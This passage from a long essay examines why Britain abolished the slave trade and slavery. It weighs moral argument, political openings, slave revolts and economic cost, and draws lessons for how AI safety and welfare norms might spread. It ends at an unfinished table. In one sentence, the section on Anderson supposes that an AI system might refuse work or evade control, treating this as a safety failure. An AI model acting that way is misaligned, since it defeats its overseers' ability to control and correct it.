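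Some places acted against slavery before Britain. Vermont's constitution of 1777 outlawed adult slavery, Pennsylvania began gradual emancipation in 1780, and Denmark decided in 1792 to end its slave trade. These cases count against the idea that everything depended on a few people in London. But Quakers campaigned in Pennsylvania too, and none of these places had nearly as much money invested in slavery as Britain. France, which did have a great deal invested, abolished colonial slavery in 1794 after the rising in Saint-Domingue, but Napoleon restored it in 1802.

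The twentieth century offers evidence that industrialisation alone would not have ended slavery. Nazi Germany used millions of forced labourers in its factories and fields, and the Soviet Union ran mines and built canals with prisoners. Neither system was plantation slavery, but both show that an industrial state can use forced labour on a huge scale when nothing in its politics prevents it. Saudi Arabia abolished slavery only in 1962, after nearly every other government had condemned it.

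Without a British abolition movement, a long delay in ending slavery seems more likely than either its survival everywhere or its prompt collapse. Machines and the growth of wage-earning towns would probably have weakened plantation slavery in time, but it could easily have lasted well into the twentieth century, a hundred years or more after Parliament ended it. This is a guess, and a historian who gives more weight to slave revolts would estimate a shorter delay. The length of the delay matters more to a forecaster than whether abolition was inevitable, because a norm about AI that arrives a century late will not help anyone who needed it in the next ten years.

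MacAskill himself leaves room for an economic cause. In Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen asked him why so many clever young people had joined effective altruism, a movement MacAskill helped found, whose members try to do the most good they can with their money and careers. MacAskill answered that altruism is "like a luxury good", because people who feel secure are freer to think about others. The same may have been true of the prosperous Dissenters who paid for the campaign against slavery. Their arguments could have been indispensable and still have worked only in a rich country.

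### Experiments on whether argument changes conduct

If moral argument can change how a nation behaves, it should sometimes change how one person behaves. Philosophers had reason to doubt that it does. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared professional ethicists with other professors on charitable giving, stealing library books, answering students' emails and many other behaviors, and found that the ethicists behaved no better.

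In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or charity. The meat group read a ten-page article by James Rachels, which argues that the pleasure of eating meat does not justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals, and discussed it for 50 minutes. They could also watch a campaign film. The researchers had campus food receipts for 495 students. In the meat group, the share of purchases that contained meat fell from 28 to 25 per cent, and the researchers estimated that the change lasted at least several weeks. The charity group's purchases did not change.

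The film might have caused that drop, or the teaching assistants might have, since those who taught the meat classes were all vegetarians. The same three philosophers, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, tested both possibilities in a replication, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023). This time 730 students read and discussed Rachels, only half the classes saw a film, and most of the assistants ate meat. The share of students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical rose from 37 per cent before the lesson to 54 per cent a few days afterwards, and the film made no detectable difference to their opinions. Meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent of purchases, but stayed constant in a comparison group of 226 students not taking the classes.

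The second drop is larger, but it comes from only 113 students whose receipts the researchers could match. Schwitzgebel and colleagues calculate that a sample that small had about an even chance of detecting an effect the size of the original one. Effects detected in small samples tend to be exaggerated, so seven percentage points is probably too high. The pandemic then prevented the researchers from following the students for as long as a year. In an earlier experiment that did last a year, Andrew Jalil and colleagues at Occidental College taught economics students about the climate and health effects of meat. Meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent of the students' purchases, then gradually returned to roughly its old level by the end of the year.

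The replication also let students pledge anonymously to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Overall, 39 per cent did, but the figure ranged from 5 per cent in one class to 79 per cent in another. One teaching assistant said a student had stood up and announced a pledge, and others seemed to follow. All these students had read the same article, so some of the difference between classes probably came from students watching one another.

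Schwitzgebel, Christopher McVey and Joshua May ran experiments comparing how arguments and stories affect charitable giving. They gave each participant a small chance of winning $10 and asked how much of it they would donate. Some participants first read a philosophical argument for giving. Others read the true story of Mamtha, a ten-year-old girl whose family a charity had helped to free from slavery in an Indian sand mine. The control group read a passage from a physics textbook. Schwitzgebel reported in *Narrative Stories Are More Effective Than Philosophical Arguments in Convincing Research Participants* (2022) that people who read the physics passage or the argument gave about $4, and those who read the story gave about $1 more. Adding the argument to the story made no detectable difference.

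The philosophers wondered if they were just bad at writing arguments, so Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman offered a $1,000 prize for a better one. They received about a hundred entries and tested twenty. According to Schwitzgebel's account in Nautilus, readers of the five finalists gave between $3.32 and $3.98 on average, compared with $2.58 in the control group. Peter Singer and Matthew Lindauer won with an argument about trachoma, an eye infection that slowly blinds children. They wrote that most parents would pay $25,000 or more to save their own child's sight. They argued that a poor child's suffering must matter more than a thousandth as much as that of the parents' own child, so a $25 donation is worthwhile.

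Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, tested a longer argument on 975 American adults, each of whom had a chance of winning $100. The argument began with Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond, whom anyone would wade in to save, and held that distance does not weaken the duty to help. It added that people favour those nearby because of how humans evolved, which does not justify doing so. Participants who read the argument promised an average of $41.83 of their possible winnings, compared with $45.51 for those who saw a photograph and description of one needy child and $35.66 for those who read nothing. The difference between the argument and the photograph could easily be chance. Lindauer and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only an increase. On the more common two-sided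 version of their main test, the argument's effect would have narrowly missed the usual standard of significance.

*Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving* (Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath, 2025) reports a further replication in three preregistered experiments. An argument for giving raised donations above the control group's, and a recipient's own story raised them more than anything else tested. People donated about the same amount whether they saw figures showing that a programme of cash gifts worked very well or figures showing that it barely worked. This is a concern for anyone whose case depends on magnitudes, as many arguments about AI risk do.

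All these participants were giving away small sums, and nobody was arguing the other side. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) tested persuasion on harder political subjects. In three experiments, 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 American voters at their doors or by telephone. In the experiment on unauthorised immigrants, canvassers who relied on arguments had no detectable effect. Otherwise identical conversations in which canvassers also swapped personal stories with voters and listened without judgement reduced hostility for at least four months. The other two experiments, on attitudes to transgender people, gave similar results.

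The effects were small, which Kalla and Broockman put at between 0.04 and 0.08 standard deviations. Even the larger figure would move someone only from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 53rd. They argue that people resist an argument because giving in means admitting they were wrong, whereas a story doesn't feel like an attack. In a later experiment, reported in *Listen for a change* (2025), a persuasive story worked just as well when the persuader did not listen attentively, which suggests that the story matters more than the listening.

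It is less certain that such effects last. *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?*, a field experiment by Brock-Petroshius and Gilens published in 2025, used similar conversations to win support for jailing fewer people. The conversations had increased support a week later, but the effects held up less well after voters heard a message from the other side, and after six months. A national campaign has to expect opposing messages all the time, such as the pamphlets the West India interest published.

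None of these experiments concerned AI, and campaigners would have trouble applying their methods to it. The worst outcomes that people fear from AI haven't happened, so safety campaigners have no equivalent of Mamtha. Campaigners for AI welfare can get a moving story of suffering by asking a chatbot for one, but listeners have no good way to check whether anyone is suffering.

### Committed minorities

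A movement doesn't have to persuade everybody if people will follow a large enough minority. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested how large that minority must be. The researchers divided 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In every round, pairs of strangers within a group each typed a name for a face in a picture, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then planted confederates who always typed a different one.

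The confederates failed when they made up 21 per cent of the group or less, and on average only 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name at the end. When they made up 25 per cent or more, most of the group switched. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

The similarity between this threshold and the fifth of British men who signed petitions means very little. Players in the naming game had no reason to prefer the old name once others had dropped it, and they lost nothing by adopting the new one. A planter, by contrast, stood to lose his labour force however many of his neighbours changed their minds. Centola and colleagues say that 25 per cent is not a universal figure. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), a review, gives estimates from other studies ranging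 from 3.5 to 40 per cent.

Models that include costs more closely resemble a costly moral reform. In *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021), the same intervention can tip a population, do almost nothing or provoke a backlash, depending on what the new behaviour costs and how much people care about fairness. High costs make tipping less likely. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) found another obstacle. When participants could decide how heavily to penalise people who broke with the majority, they set the penalty too high, and harmful norms survived. The first people to break with the majority tended to be more willing to take risks, as Lay was.

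### From persuaded individuals to national policy

These experiments show that moral argument sometimes changes what people do, but they are only indirect evidence about national policy. They cannot show that moral argument ended slavery, because no experiment has involved persuading a country to pay for a reform as expensive as abolition.

Average effects may understate what argument can do, because movements depend on unusual people. Suppose a thousand students read an essay on slavery, 999 of them forget it, and one gives up his career to fight the slave trade. An experimenter who measured the average would report no effect. Clarkson was such a student, although the essay that moved him was his own. Lindauer and colleagues make a related point about effective altruists, many of whom say Singer's writing on poverty persuaded them to give.

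Experiments on private conduct may also understate support for a law. After the second meat lesson, over half the students thought that eating factory-farmed meat was wrong, yet the great majority of them went on buying meat. Such students might still vote to ban factory farms, because a ban would bind everyone and voting requires almost no sacrifice. The same reasoning helps explain how people could petition against slavery while still eating sugar grown by slaves. It also suggests that forecasters should expect public opinion to affect AI laws before it affects which AI products people buy.

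But persuaded citizens still need a legislature that will act, and the petitioners of 1792 waited fifteen years for one. If argument and campaigning were the main cause of reform, its timing should follow the strength of the campaign much more closely. For AI, the strongest evidence for the moral account would be a company or government adopting an expensive commitment soon after a campaign demanded it, with no fall in cost, election or scandal in between.

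### Elmore's comparison with slavery

Some AI campaigners see themselves as heirs to the abolitionists. Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, a group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI. In December 2025 she published an imaginary online argument set in 1858, in which an effective altruist whose uncle owns slaves complains to an abolitionist about being lumped in with slaveholders. The abolitionist suggests opposing the uncle and joining the movement. The effective altruist calls this extreme, asks what would happen to the career they had trained for, running plantations, and then refuses to help because the abolitionist has been rude. Elmore was criticizing people who believe AI may be catastrophic but work at the companies building it, or stay on good terms with those who do.

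A commenter who worked mainly on animal welfare, and had often compared factory farming with slavery, found it distasteful to compare AI with slavery. The commenter wrote that reasonable people disagree about how dangerous AI is, and that human-level AI may never arrive, whereas millions of people suffered under slavery. A defender of the comparison replied that this objection doesn't apply to people who take safety jobs at AI companies, because they generally do believe the danger is that great. That reply may work against people who hold that belief, but it doesn't help persuade anyone else. The British campaigners didn't have this difficulty, because they could prove that the slave trade existed and show people the shackles.

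In the same thread, the commenter who defended the comparison doubted that many effective altruists would have been abolitionists, given how many still eat meat. Another commenter replied that an abolitionist was a person who wanted slavery abolished, and that refusing to buy slave-grown goods was a much higher standard, which very few people met. History supports this reply. Most supporters of the campaign against slavery were people who signed petitions, and the campaign accepted those who still consumed slave-grown sugar.

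Much of the evidence is against using the comparison as a tactic. Anthis and Anthis advise campaigners to treat people in a harmful industry as unlucky investors and to blame society as a whole. Kalla and Broockman argue that condemnation makes people defend the views they already hold. The best precedent for Elmore's side is the Quakers, who threatened slave traders with expulsion. The threat had force because the traders wanted to remain Quakers. Effective altruism is also a small community whose members care what the others think, so shame might work there even though it would fail with the general public.

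The comparison between running a plantation and doing safety research at an AI company is weakest where it assumes the two jobs are alike. Someone who ran a plantation kept slaves at work, and running it kindly did not free them. A safety researcher may make a disaster less likely, or may make the company look responsible while it builds something dangerous. Which of these happens is a question of fact, and the answer could differ between companies. The abolitionists depended on people who knew the slave trade from the inside. Alexander Falconbridge, a surgeon who had sailed on slave ships, described conditions below deck to Clarkson and later testified before Parliament, though he did both after leaving the trade.

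## The case that political openings and elites decide

Scholars who credit political openings for the spread of norms argue that people can hold a moral belief for generations without acting on it. In their view, people act when events make the belief useful to them, and governments act when they need the support of those who hold it.

### Brown on the gap between belief and action

Christopher Leslie Brown, a historian at Columbia University, wrote *Moral Capital* (2006) to explain why Britons organised against the slave trade in the late 1780s and not earlier. Disapproval of slavery was much older. Roman lawyers thought it contrary to nature, and in the sixteenth century the friar Bartolomé de las Casas challenged the Spanish crown's right to enslave the people it had conquered in the Americas. But such critics attacked particular practices. Most Europeans who gave slavery any thought considered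 it regrettable but accepted it as part of how the world worked.

In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown describes a wide gap between holding a view and acting on it, and compares slavery to eating meat. He told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that he eats a lot of meat though he finds the ethical case for it indefensible, and that he walks past homeless people in a New York winter, thinks it shouldn't be this way, and goes to work. On this account, the students who kept buying meat after a lesson had persuaded them it was wrong were behaving normally, and the thing to explain is why anyone ever acts differently.

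Brown's explanation is the American Revolution. When Parliament taxed the American colonies in the 1760s, the colonists could not rely on their rights as Britons, because Parliament was sovereign under the British constitution. They appealed instead to natural rights, which no parliament could take away. Anthony Benezet, a Quaker in Philadelphia who wrote and distributed antislavery pamphlets, asked about the natural rights of the people the colonists owned. British writers asked the same thing to make the rebels look like hypocrites, and the colonists replied that British ships had brought the slaves. Neither the British writers nor the colonists meant to free anyone, and Brown compares their exchange to a schoolyard quarrel.

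The quarrel nevertheless changed how people thought about slavery. Each side now blamed identifiable people for it, so slavery no longer looked like a fact of life. Once slaveholding was seen as a sign of bad character, people could show their own good character by opposing it. Brown uses the term "moral capital" for the standing that people and nations gain by being seen to act morally, and Britain had a use for that standing after it lost the war.

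The Revolution also split the slaveholders. Brown thinks that without it, slaveholders on the mainland and in the Caribbean would have resisted any interference from London. The mainland colonists had rebelled over the Tea Act, which lowered the duty on tea, and they would hardly have accepted rules about their slaves. He thinks some northern colonies, especially Massachusetts, might have outlawed slavery on their own, but he doubts that the British campaign would have taken the form it did.

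The people who took up the cause had other purposes too. American Quakers first renounced slaveholding to recover the strictness of their founders, as a test of who was a real Quaker. When they asked wealthy Quakers in London to lobby Parliament, the Londoners at first refused because they did not want the attention, and Quakers did not petition Parliament until 1783. Evangelicals in the Church of England wanted to make the whole country more religious. Wilberforce wrote in his diary in 1787 that God had given him two objects, ending the slave trade and reforming the nation's manners. His work against the slave trade won him a hearing among people who found his campaign for better manners tiresome. Clarkson was ambitious, and Brown thinks he saw the campaign against the slave trade as a way to make his name. Brown makes an exception only for Benezet, but he does not think the others were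 insincere. He thinks people usually join a cause because it fits with other things they care about.

This account explains the timing better than a general growth of humane feeling does. But it still depends on moral belief, because nobody can embarrass an opponent over something the audience thinks harmless. Brown now gives more weight to changes in ideas than he did when he wrote the book. Lawyers had once justified slavery as a mercy, on the theory that a slave was a prisoner of war whose captor had spared his life. By the middle of the eighteenth century, educated readers found this theory ridiculous, partly because of Montesquieu's *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). So moral argument had helped discredit a defense of slavery before the Revolution gave anyone a reason to use the issue against opponents.

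Brown also confines his strongest claim about contingency to the start of the movement. Britain always had an antislavery lobby from 1787 to 1838, and he agreed with his interviewer at 80,000 Hours that such a lobby could keep trying until circumstances were favorable. Those circumstances were a change of ministry in 1806 and electoral reform in 1832, which had almost nothing to do with slavery.

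### The saintly logroll

In an ordinary logroll, one legislator votes for another's bridge in return for a vote for a harbour. Moral activists make poor partners for such trades because they won't compromise on their cause and disagree with one another about everything else, so they have no other votes to offer. A party that allies with them has to accept the cost of their programme and can hope only to gain their goodwill and share some of their reputation. Kaufmann and Pape call this a saintly logroll, after the abolitionists' nickname.

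They expect one to form under three conditions. The party in power must fear losing it. Adopting the cause must make that party look more legitimate, preferably without shifting the balance of power at home. And the activists must be able to work with more than one party, because a party that can count on their votes has no need to make concessions to win them.

In the years before 1807, few members of Parliament were firmly committed for or against the slave trade. According to estimates collected by Kaufmann and Pape, Wilberforce could rely on about thirty members of the Commons and the West India interest on between twenty and thirty-six. The House had 658 members after 1801. The result depended on the aristocratic majority, most of them Tories, who faced demands for a wider franchise and for equal rights for Catholics and Dissenters. Of these reforms, abolition threatened them least because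 it would mainly affect places overseas. Granting it could satisfy respectable reformers and separate them from the radicals. The Whigs also wanted most of the other reforms but could get only abolition.

A political opening for abolition nearly came in Britain in 1792, but the French Revolution prevented it. After the execution of Louis XVI, British conservatives regarded every reform as a step towards revolution. Abolition seemed like a French cause because British republicans all supported it and revolutionary France had abolished slavery. One pamphlet accused Wilberforce and Clarkson of being Jacobins, the most radical of the French revolutionaries. Napoleon ended this association by restoring slavery in 1802, which meant that abolition now set Britain apart from its enemy. The naval victory at Trafalgar in 1805 made the empire safer. In January 1806 the prime minister, William Pitt,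 died.

Pitt's record is good evidence that political openings matter. He believed in abolition, spoke and voted for it, and let Wilberforce bring in bill after bill, but in nearly nineteen years in office he never made it a government measure. Hardly anyone's opinion of the slave trade changed between Pitt's last year and the first year of the coalition that followed him, under Grenville and the Whig leader Charles James Fox. But the coalition contained men who had supported abolition for years and could agree on little else. It passed abolition and fell within weeks, in a dispute over Catholic rights.

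### Stephen's tactic of 1806

The abolitionists still had to get a first bill through Parliament. James Stephen, a lawyer who had practised in the Caribbean and married Wilberforce's sister, found a way to use the war with France. In *War in Disguise* (1805), he argued that neutral ships, mostly American, were keeping France's colonies in business. British slave ships also helped rival colonies when they sold captives to foreign planters, or to planters in captured colonies that Britain might have to hand back at the peace. Banning these sales would deny labour to the enemy. Members could vote for the ban without taking a view on slavery, and planters in the older British islands had little reason to defend a trade that supplied their competitors.

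The resulting Act of May 1806 ended most of the British slave trade, and left the West India interest much less to defend the following year. How much the disguise helped is uncertain. Kaufmann and Pape call it a thin pretence that fooled no one. When an opponent in the Lords accused Grenville of smuggling in abolition, he answered that if this were true he would be "glad indeed, not of the disguise, but of the abolition". A transparent pretext can still give a nervous member something to tell his friends. But the government already wanted abolition and had the votes to attempt it, so the tactic probably made an existing opening easier to use.

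### The Dissenters' votes

By 1833 the abolitionists could offer politicians votes as well as respectability. The Duke of Wellington's Tory government had split its own party by conceding civil rights to Dissenters in 1828 and to Catholics in 1829. A depression and two bad harvests followed, then riots across the south of England. The Whigs took office, and after their Reform Act Dissenters made up about a fifth of the electorate. Where historians can identify Dissenters' votes in the elections of 1830 and 1832, between 70 and 97 per cent went to the Whigs. The Wesleyan Methodists, about 8 per cent of voters, mattered most. They were conservative on most subjects, but in these years they voted mainly on slavery.

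When Parliament freed the slaves, the Whigs and their allies had won nearly 500 of its 658 seats. With that majority they could put the abolitionists off, and they did for some months, until Buxton threatened in April 1833 to introduce his own motion. The Dissenters had leverage because they had helped elect this majority and the Whigs needed to be re-elected.

The elections from 1835 to 1857 are a better example of activists holding the balance of power. The gap between the two main parties was between 4 and 16 per cent of the vote, less than the Dissenters' share of the electorate. In 1841 the Whig government proposed to cut the duties that kept out slave-grown foreign sugar. Robert Peel, the Conservative leader, took the abolitionists' side. Thirty-three Whig members deserted, and the government fell. Politicians in both parties could see the danger of offending the Dissenters. But in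 1846 the Dissenters lost on the same duties to a mass campaign for cheaper food.

The theory covers two different bargains. In 1807 a ruling class gained some popularity among people who mostly could not vote, while in the 1830s and 1840s parties competed for a bloc of voters. Kaufmann and Pape acknowledge that they developed the theory from the case it explains, and they call for tests on other cases, such as Norway's foreign aid and the end of slavery in France.

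### Reforming Britain first

Kaufmann and Pape doubt that sympathy for Africans would have sustained such an expensive campaign. Dissenters had grievances of their own. The law barred them from the universities and many public offices, and made them pay tithes to the Church of England and marry in its chapels. They saw the aristocracy, the Church and the planters as parts of one corrupt system. In the colonies, planters persecuted Dissenting missionaries while Anglican clergy looked on, and the Church owned two plantations in Barbados. Wellington also connected the causes, predicting in 1833 that the Dissenters would not stop until they had destroyed the Church and freed the slaves.

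Kaufmann and Pape turn this into a general claim about who will accept a large sacrifice. If people think their country is basically just, they have a reason to preserve its strength, because a weakened country can do less good later. Some British conservatives opposed abolition on these grounds while agreeing that slavery was wrong. People who think their country is rotten care more about redeeming it than keeping it rich. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that a costly effort on behalf of foreigners is most likely when it is part of a programme to reform the activists' own society.

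The campaign's publicity is some evidence against them. Campaigners used Wedgwood's kneeling slave and the plan of the *Brookes* to arouse pity for Africans, and they presumably knew their audience. But people may have signed petitions out of pity while fear for Britain kept the organisers at work for fifty years. The two motives are also hard to separate. A Baptist who expected God to punish Britain for its cruelty to Africans feared for Britain only because he already thought the cruelty was a great wrong.

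### Revolts by the enslaved

Slaves put pressure on Parliament independently of the parties' need for votes. Individuals had always escaped when they could, and some founded free communities in the mountains and forests. Revolts against a whole colony seldom succeeded before 1791, because masters tortured and mutilated those who resisted and skin colour marked out anyone who got away. The revolution in Saint-Domingue was the exception, winning immediate freedom without compensation and, by 1804, an independent state, Haiti.

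The uprising in Saint-Domingue probably hurt the British abolitionists at first, because their opponents blamed them for stirring up slaves. Britain invaded the colony in 1793, lost well over 10,000 soldiers there, most of them to disease, and withdrew in 1798. After that, the abolitionists could argue that every shipload of captives added to the danger of revolt in Jamaica. Cabot (2024), in *From rebellion to emancipation*, calls the Haitian war of independence instrumental in bringing about the 1807 Act, and HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) credits the movement's revival to resistance overseas as well as to activists at home. Other governments tried to keep the example from spreading. According to The New Republic, no Western country fully recognised Haiti until it agreed to compensate its former planters, and in 1825 France imposed a bill worth about $37 billion in today's money.

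In August 1823, news from London set off a revolt in Demerara. Arnott's *Examining the Interest* recounts that Quamina Gladstone and his son Jack led it believing that Parliament had voted to free the slaves and that the colonists were hiding this. Parliament had passed only Canning's resolutions in favour of gradual improvement. The colonists put the rising down with gunfire, torture and executions. A court martial sentenced a missionary, John Smith, to death for his supposed part in it, and he died in prison. This outraged Dissenters in Britain, yet the government conceded very little. Brown wrote in the *London Review of Books* in 2021 that Canning put off slavery's opponents by pretending to agree with them, and let people with West Indian interests decide which reforms were suitable.

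The revolt in Jamaica at the end of 1831 had a much greater effect. The planters' militias killed hundreds of black Jamaicans, burned Baptist and Methodist chapels and tried to court-martial two missionaries, just as Dissenters were about to gain the vote. In *The Interest*, which Cabot reviews, the historian Michael Taylor argues that the revolt persuaded Whig ministers that slavery itself was causing the violence and that they could expect more of it for as long as slavery lasted.

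One objection is that slaves rebelled throughout history, so their revolts cannot explain why Britain acted when it did. Tam makes this point about the years from 1787 to 1807 in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*. The objection is weaker against an explanation that combines revolts with political openings. When slaves in Demerara revolted, a Tory government friendly to the planters was in power, and emancipation was still ten years away. Emancipation came less than two years after the revolt in Jamaica, which began under a Whig government that needed Dissenters' votes. The comparison is imperfect, because the Jamaican revolt was also several times larger. The revolts were also not wholly separate from British politics, since the Demerara rebels were acting on what they thought Parliament had done.

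### Anderson on resistance and moral bias

Revolts may also have changed what people believed. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2014) treats abolition as a case study in how societies correct their moral mistakes. She thinks they do it by trying new ways of living, and that they are more likely to correct a bias when everyone affected takes part in trying them and judging the results.

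She argues that people who can enforce their wishes on others tend to confuse what they want with what is right, and that further argument among themselves does not correct this. American abolitionists appealed to the Golden Rule and to the equality of all people before God. Slaveholders accepted both principles but denied that either ruled out slavery. Even opponents of slavery were prone to this confusion. The French philosopher Condorcet believed in universal human rights but wanted emancipation to be gradual. In Tam's retelling of Anderson's account, he imagined that freed slaves would form vengeful mobs, and that their former masters, whose crimes he knew about, could teach them to use freedom responsibly. After emancipation, white observers blamed laziness when freed people refused to work long hours, but many of the freed people were growing their own food, recovering from injuries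 and spending time with their families.

Anderson's remedy is "contention," which includes strikes, boycotts, disobedience and rebellion. It makes the powerful listen, because they can no longer get their way by routine. It also gives them evidence. When black soldiers fought well, it became harder to claim that black people were unfit for freedom. Slaves in the French Caribbean and the American South also won concessions from the authorities through smaller acts of resistance, such as running away, breaking tools and fighting back against violent masters. These concessions included free Saturday afternoons and a right to lodge complaints.

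This fits Haiti and the American Civil War better than it fits the British campaign. Tam points out that most members of that campaign were white Britons. Former slaves such as Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano wrote influential books but were a small minority. Most Britons also had no false belief to correct, since the trade's defenders in Parliament avoided the moral question and talked about commerce. Anderson's example of a changed mind is John Newton, a devout slave-ship captain. He had no scruples about the trade until abolitionists began to challenge it, according to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*. Tam replies that Newton may have changed his mind privately before the movement began and only later become willing to say so.

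Tam thinks Britons went along with the slave trade because other Britons did, and that the abolitionists broke this social norm by making the trade a matter of national honour. This is close to Brown's account, and it explains the gap between belief and action without assuming that anyone was confused about slavery.

Critics also object that Anderson draws a general law from one case, the end of slavery, and mostly from how it happened in America. If bias weakens only when the oppressed resist, then animals, small children and future generations can expect no protection, because they cannot organise. Yet legislatures have passed laws to protect all of them. Parliament banned cruelty to cattle in 1822, and two years later Buxton and Wilberforce helped found the society that became the RSPCA. A defender of Anderson could fairly answer that such laws tend to be weak where they would require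 the most sacrifice, and that the 1822 Act did not prevent factory farming. But a defender who says this accepts that resistance is not strictly necessary, and can make only the more modest claim that people who legislate for those who can't answer back will often misjudge what they need and seldom sacrifice much for them.

Neither side of this dispute fits AI systems well. A system might be able to refuse work or evade control, but its developer would treat that as a safety failure and tighten its restrictions, much as Haiti's revolution first made British conservatives more afraid of reform. A system can also describe its own interests, but developers train what it says about itself, so its complaints and its claims of contentment are both weak evidence. If Anderson is right about bias, companies will tend to adopt the welfare commitments that suit them and will have no reliable way to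 learn which ones they got wrong.

### What the view predicts

If political openings decide which norms spread, costly norms should arrive in bursts separated by long periods in which campaigners achieve little. Britain's record on slavery fits this pattern. Parliament acted against the slave trade in 1806–7 and against slavery itself in 1833, each time within three years of a change of government, and moral disapproval didn't rise and fall to match. Someone forecasting AI norms on this basis would pay less attention to the trend in public concern and more to elections, scandals and changes of leadership, including those that have nothing to do with AI.

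But a crisis can stop reform as well as hasten it. In 1793, fear of revolution stopped reform in Britain because the country's rulers thought concessions would encourage the unrest, but in 1832 the same fear hastened reform because enough of them thought concessions would end it. A disaster involving AI could likewise lead a government to impose binding rules on developers, or convince it that it needs more powerful systems to defend itself. Forecasters would have to ask which response would help the people in office.

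The view also implies that a small group can matter more than a large one. Kaufmann and Pape point to the American anti-abortion movement, which has the numbers and commitment the abolitionists had but cannot play the parties off against each other because it is tied to one. Voters who worry about AI but would never change their vote over it have little leverage, but a few per cent who would change it could get a law passed in a close election. Employees may have similar leverage over a company if they are hard to replace and willing to leave over a broken promise.

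On this view, AI welfare norms are less likely to spread than AI safety norms, because few voters or ministers would gain directly from them. They would have the best chance as a minor part of a larger programme, such as a campaign against the power of AI companies, just as Dissenters opposed slavery along with bishops and rotten boroughs. Kaufmann and Pape would also expect the first costly law to come from one powerful country during a domestic upheaval, rather than from a treaty.

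This view's weakness is that some government is always in trouble, so a historian can find an opening behind almost any reform. A forecaster can avoid this by naming the opening in advance, such as a coalition that would fall without a particular group's support, and by counting the openings that led to no reform. Steady adoption of the norms through several changes of government would count against the view. So would a government or company taking on an expensive commitment when it needed nobody's support.

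## What abolition cost Britain

Most of the estimated cost of abolition depends on what Britain would have earned from slavery after Parliament banned the slave trade. Economic historians find this much harder to estimate than what the sugar colonies were worth at the time of the ban, for which they have good figures.

### The slave economy in 1805

Drescher called his book *Econocide* because he thought Britain had knowingly damaged a thriving part of its own economy. According to figures that Kaufmann and Pape take largely from him, British ships carried 52 per cent of the captives who crossed the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805. British colonies grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805–6. Both shares were rising. The British West Indies accounted for 21 per cent of Britain's overseas trade in 1803–7, their highest share ever. Their sugar was worth about 4 per cent of Britain's national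 income.

The Atlantic slave trade as a whole was also close to its peak. Traders landed 771,000 captives in the Americas during the 1790s, slightly fewer than in the 1780s, the record decade.

The colonies declined after the ban. Over the next thirty-five years, British West Indian sugar production fell by nearly 25 per cent, while production in competing slave economies rose by more than 210 per cent. By 1850 Britain's share of the world's sugar had dropped to 15 per cent. Demand for sugar was growing, and planters in Cuba and Brazil, who could still buy captives, met it. Drescher's side therefore argues that Williams reversed cause and effect, and that abolition ruined the sugar colonies.

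Defenders of Williams can reply that choosing 1805 makes British sugar look stronger than it was. The revolution in Saint-Domingue had removed Britain's largest competitor, so the British share of the market would have risen sharply even if British planters had grown no more sugar. Ryden's Jamaican prices also show that planters could supply a record share of the world's sugar and still earn less from it.

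This is good evidence against the view that the planters were prospering in 1807, but it doesn't show that they had no future. Britain had captured Trinidad and Demerara, which had plenty of fresh soil, and the later growth of sugar production in Cuba and Brazil shows that customers would have bought more sugar. The glut would probably have ended, as gluts in growing industries usually do.

The debates in Parliament also provide evidence for Williams's view. Santin (2014) analysed the speeches and found that the ban passed once abolitionist members had deliberately added more economic arguments to their moral ones. This finding is hard to reconcile with the view of the reviewer of Ryden's book, who thought economic arguments played little part in the Commons. If Santin is right, the abolitionists believed that wavering members wanted reassurance about money, but they had good reason to offer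 it whether or not it was true. Kaufmann and Pape write that abolitionist leaders usually played down the cost of each step, while their opponents publicised it energetically and people with no stake tended to expect the worst.

The decline thesis is more plausible for 1833 than for 1807. By the time Parliament freed the slaves, the colonies had gone a generation without new captives, and foreign rivals had overtaken them. A defender of Williams can make this argument and still accept all of Drescher's figures for 1805. But the colonies had declined partly because Britain abolished the slave trade in 1807. If that trade was valuable, and giving it up left Britain with less to lose in 1833, then emancipation was cheap only because Britain had already taken a large loss by ending the trade.

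It is also unclear how far the colonies had declined by 1833. The fall of nearly 25 per cent covers the years up to about 1842, so it includes the disruption that followed emancipation. The colonies' share of world production fell as they lost ground to competitors, but their own output could still have been fairly steady.

Historians disagree about which side has won. Kaufmann and Pape dismissed the decline thesis in 1999, but in 2026 James Walvin, an emeritus professor of history at York, wrote in History Today's *Why Did Britain Abolish the Slave Trade?* that a consensus for economic causes had formed this century, and traced it to Williams. Mullen's *Henry Dundas* (2021) gives West Indian decline a smaller role, as one of several forces, along with a growing belief in free labour, that historians say made abolition convenient. The thesis has also had a following outside universities.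 According to The New York Review of Books, speakers from England to Guyana repeated it at the 150th anniversary of emancipation in 1984, and scorned the idea that Britain had freed its slaves for humanitarian reasons.

### Kaufmann and Pape's estimate

Kaufmann and Pape estimated that the campaign against slavery cost Britain an average of 1.78 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. They divided the cost into eight items. The right-hand column below separates money that somebody paid from income that Britain might have earned.

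| Source of loss | Per cent of national income a year | Kind of estimate |
|---|---|---|
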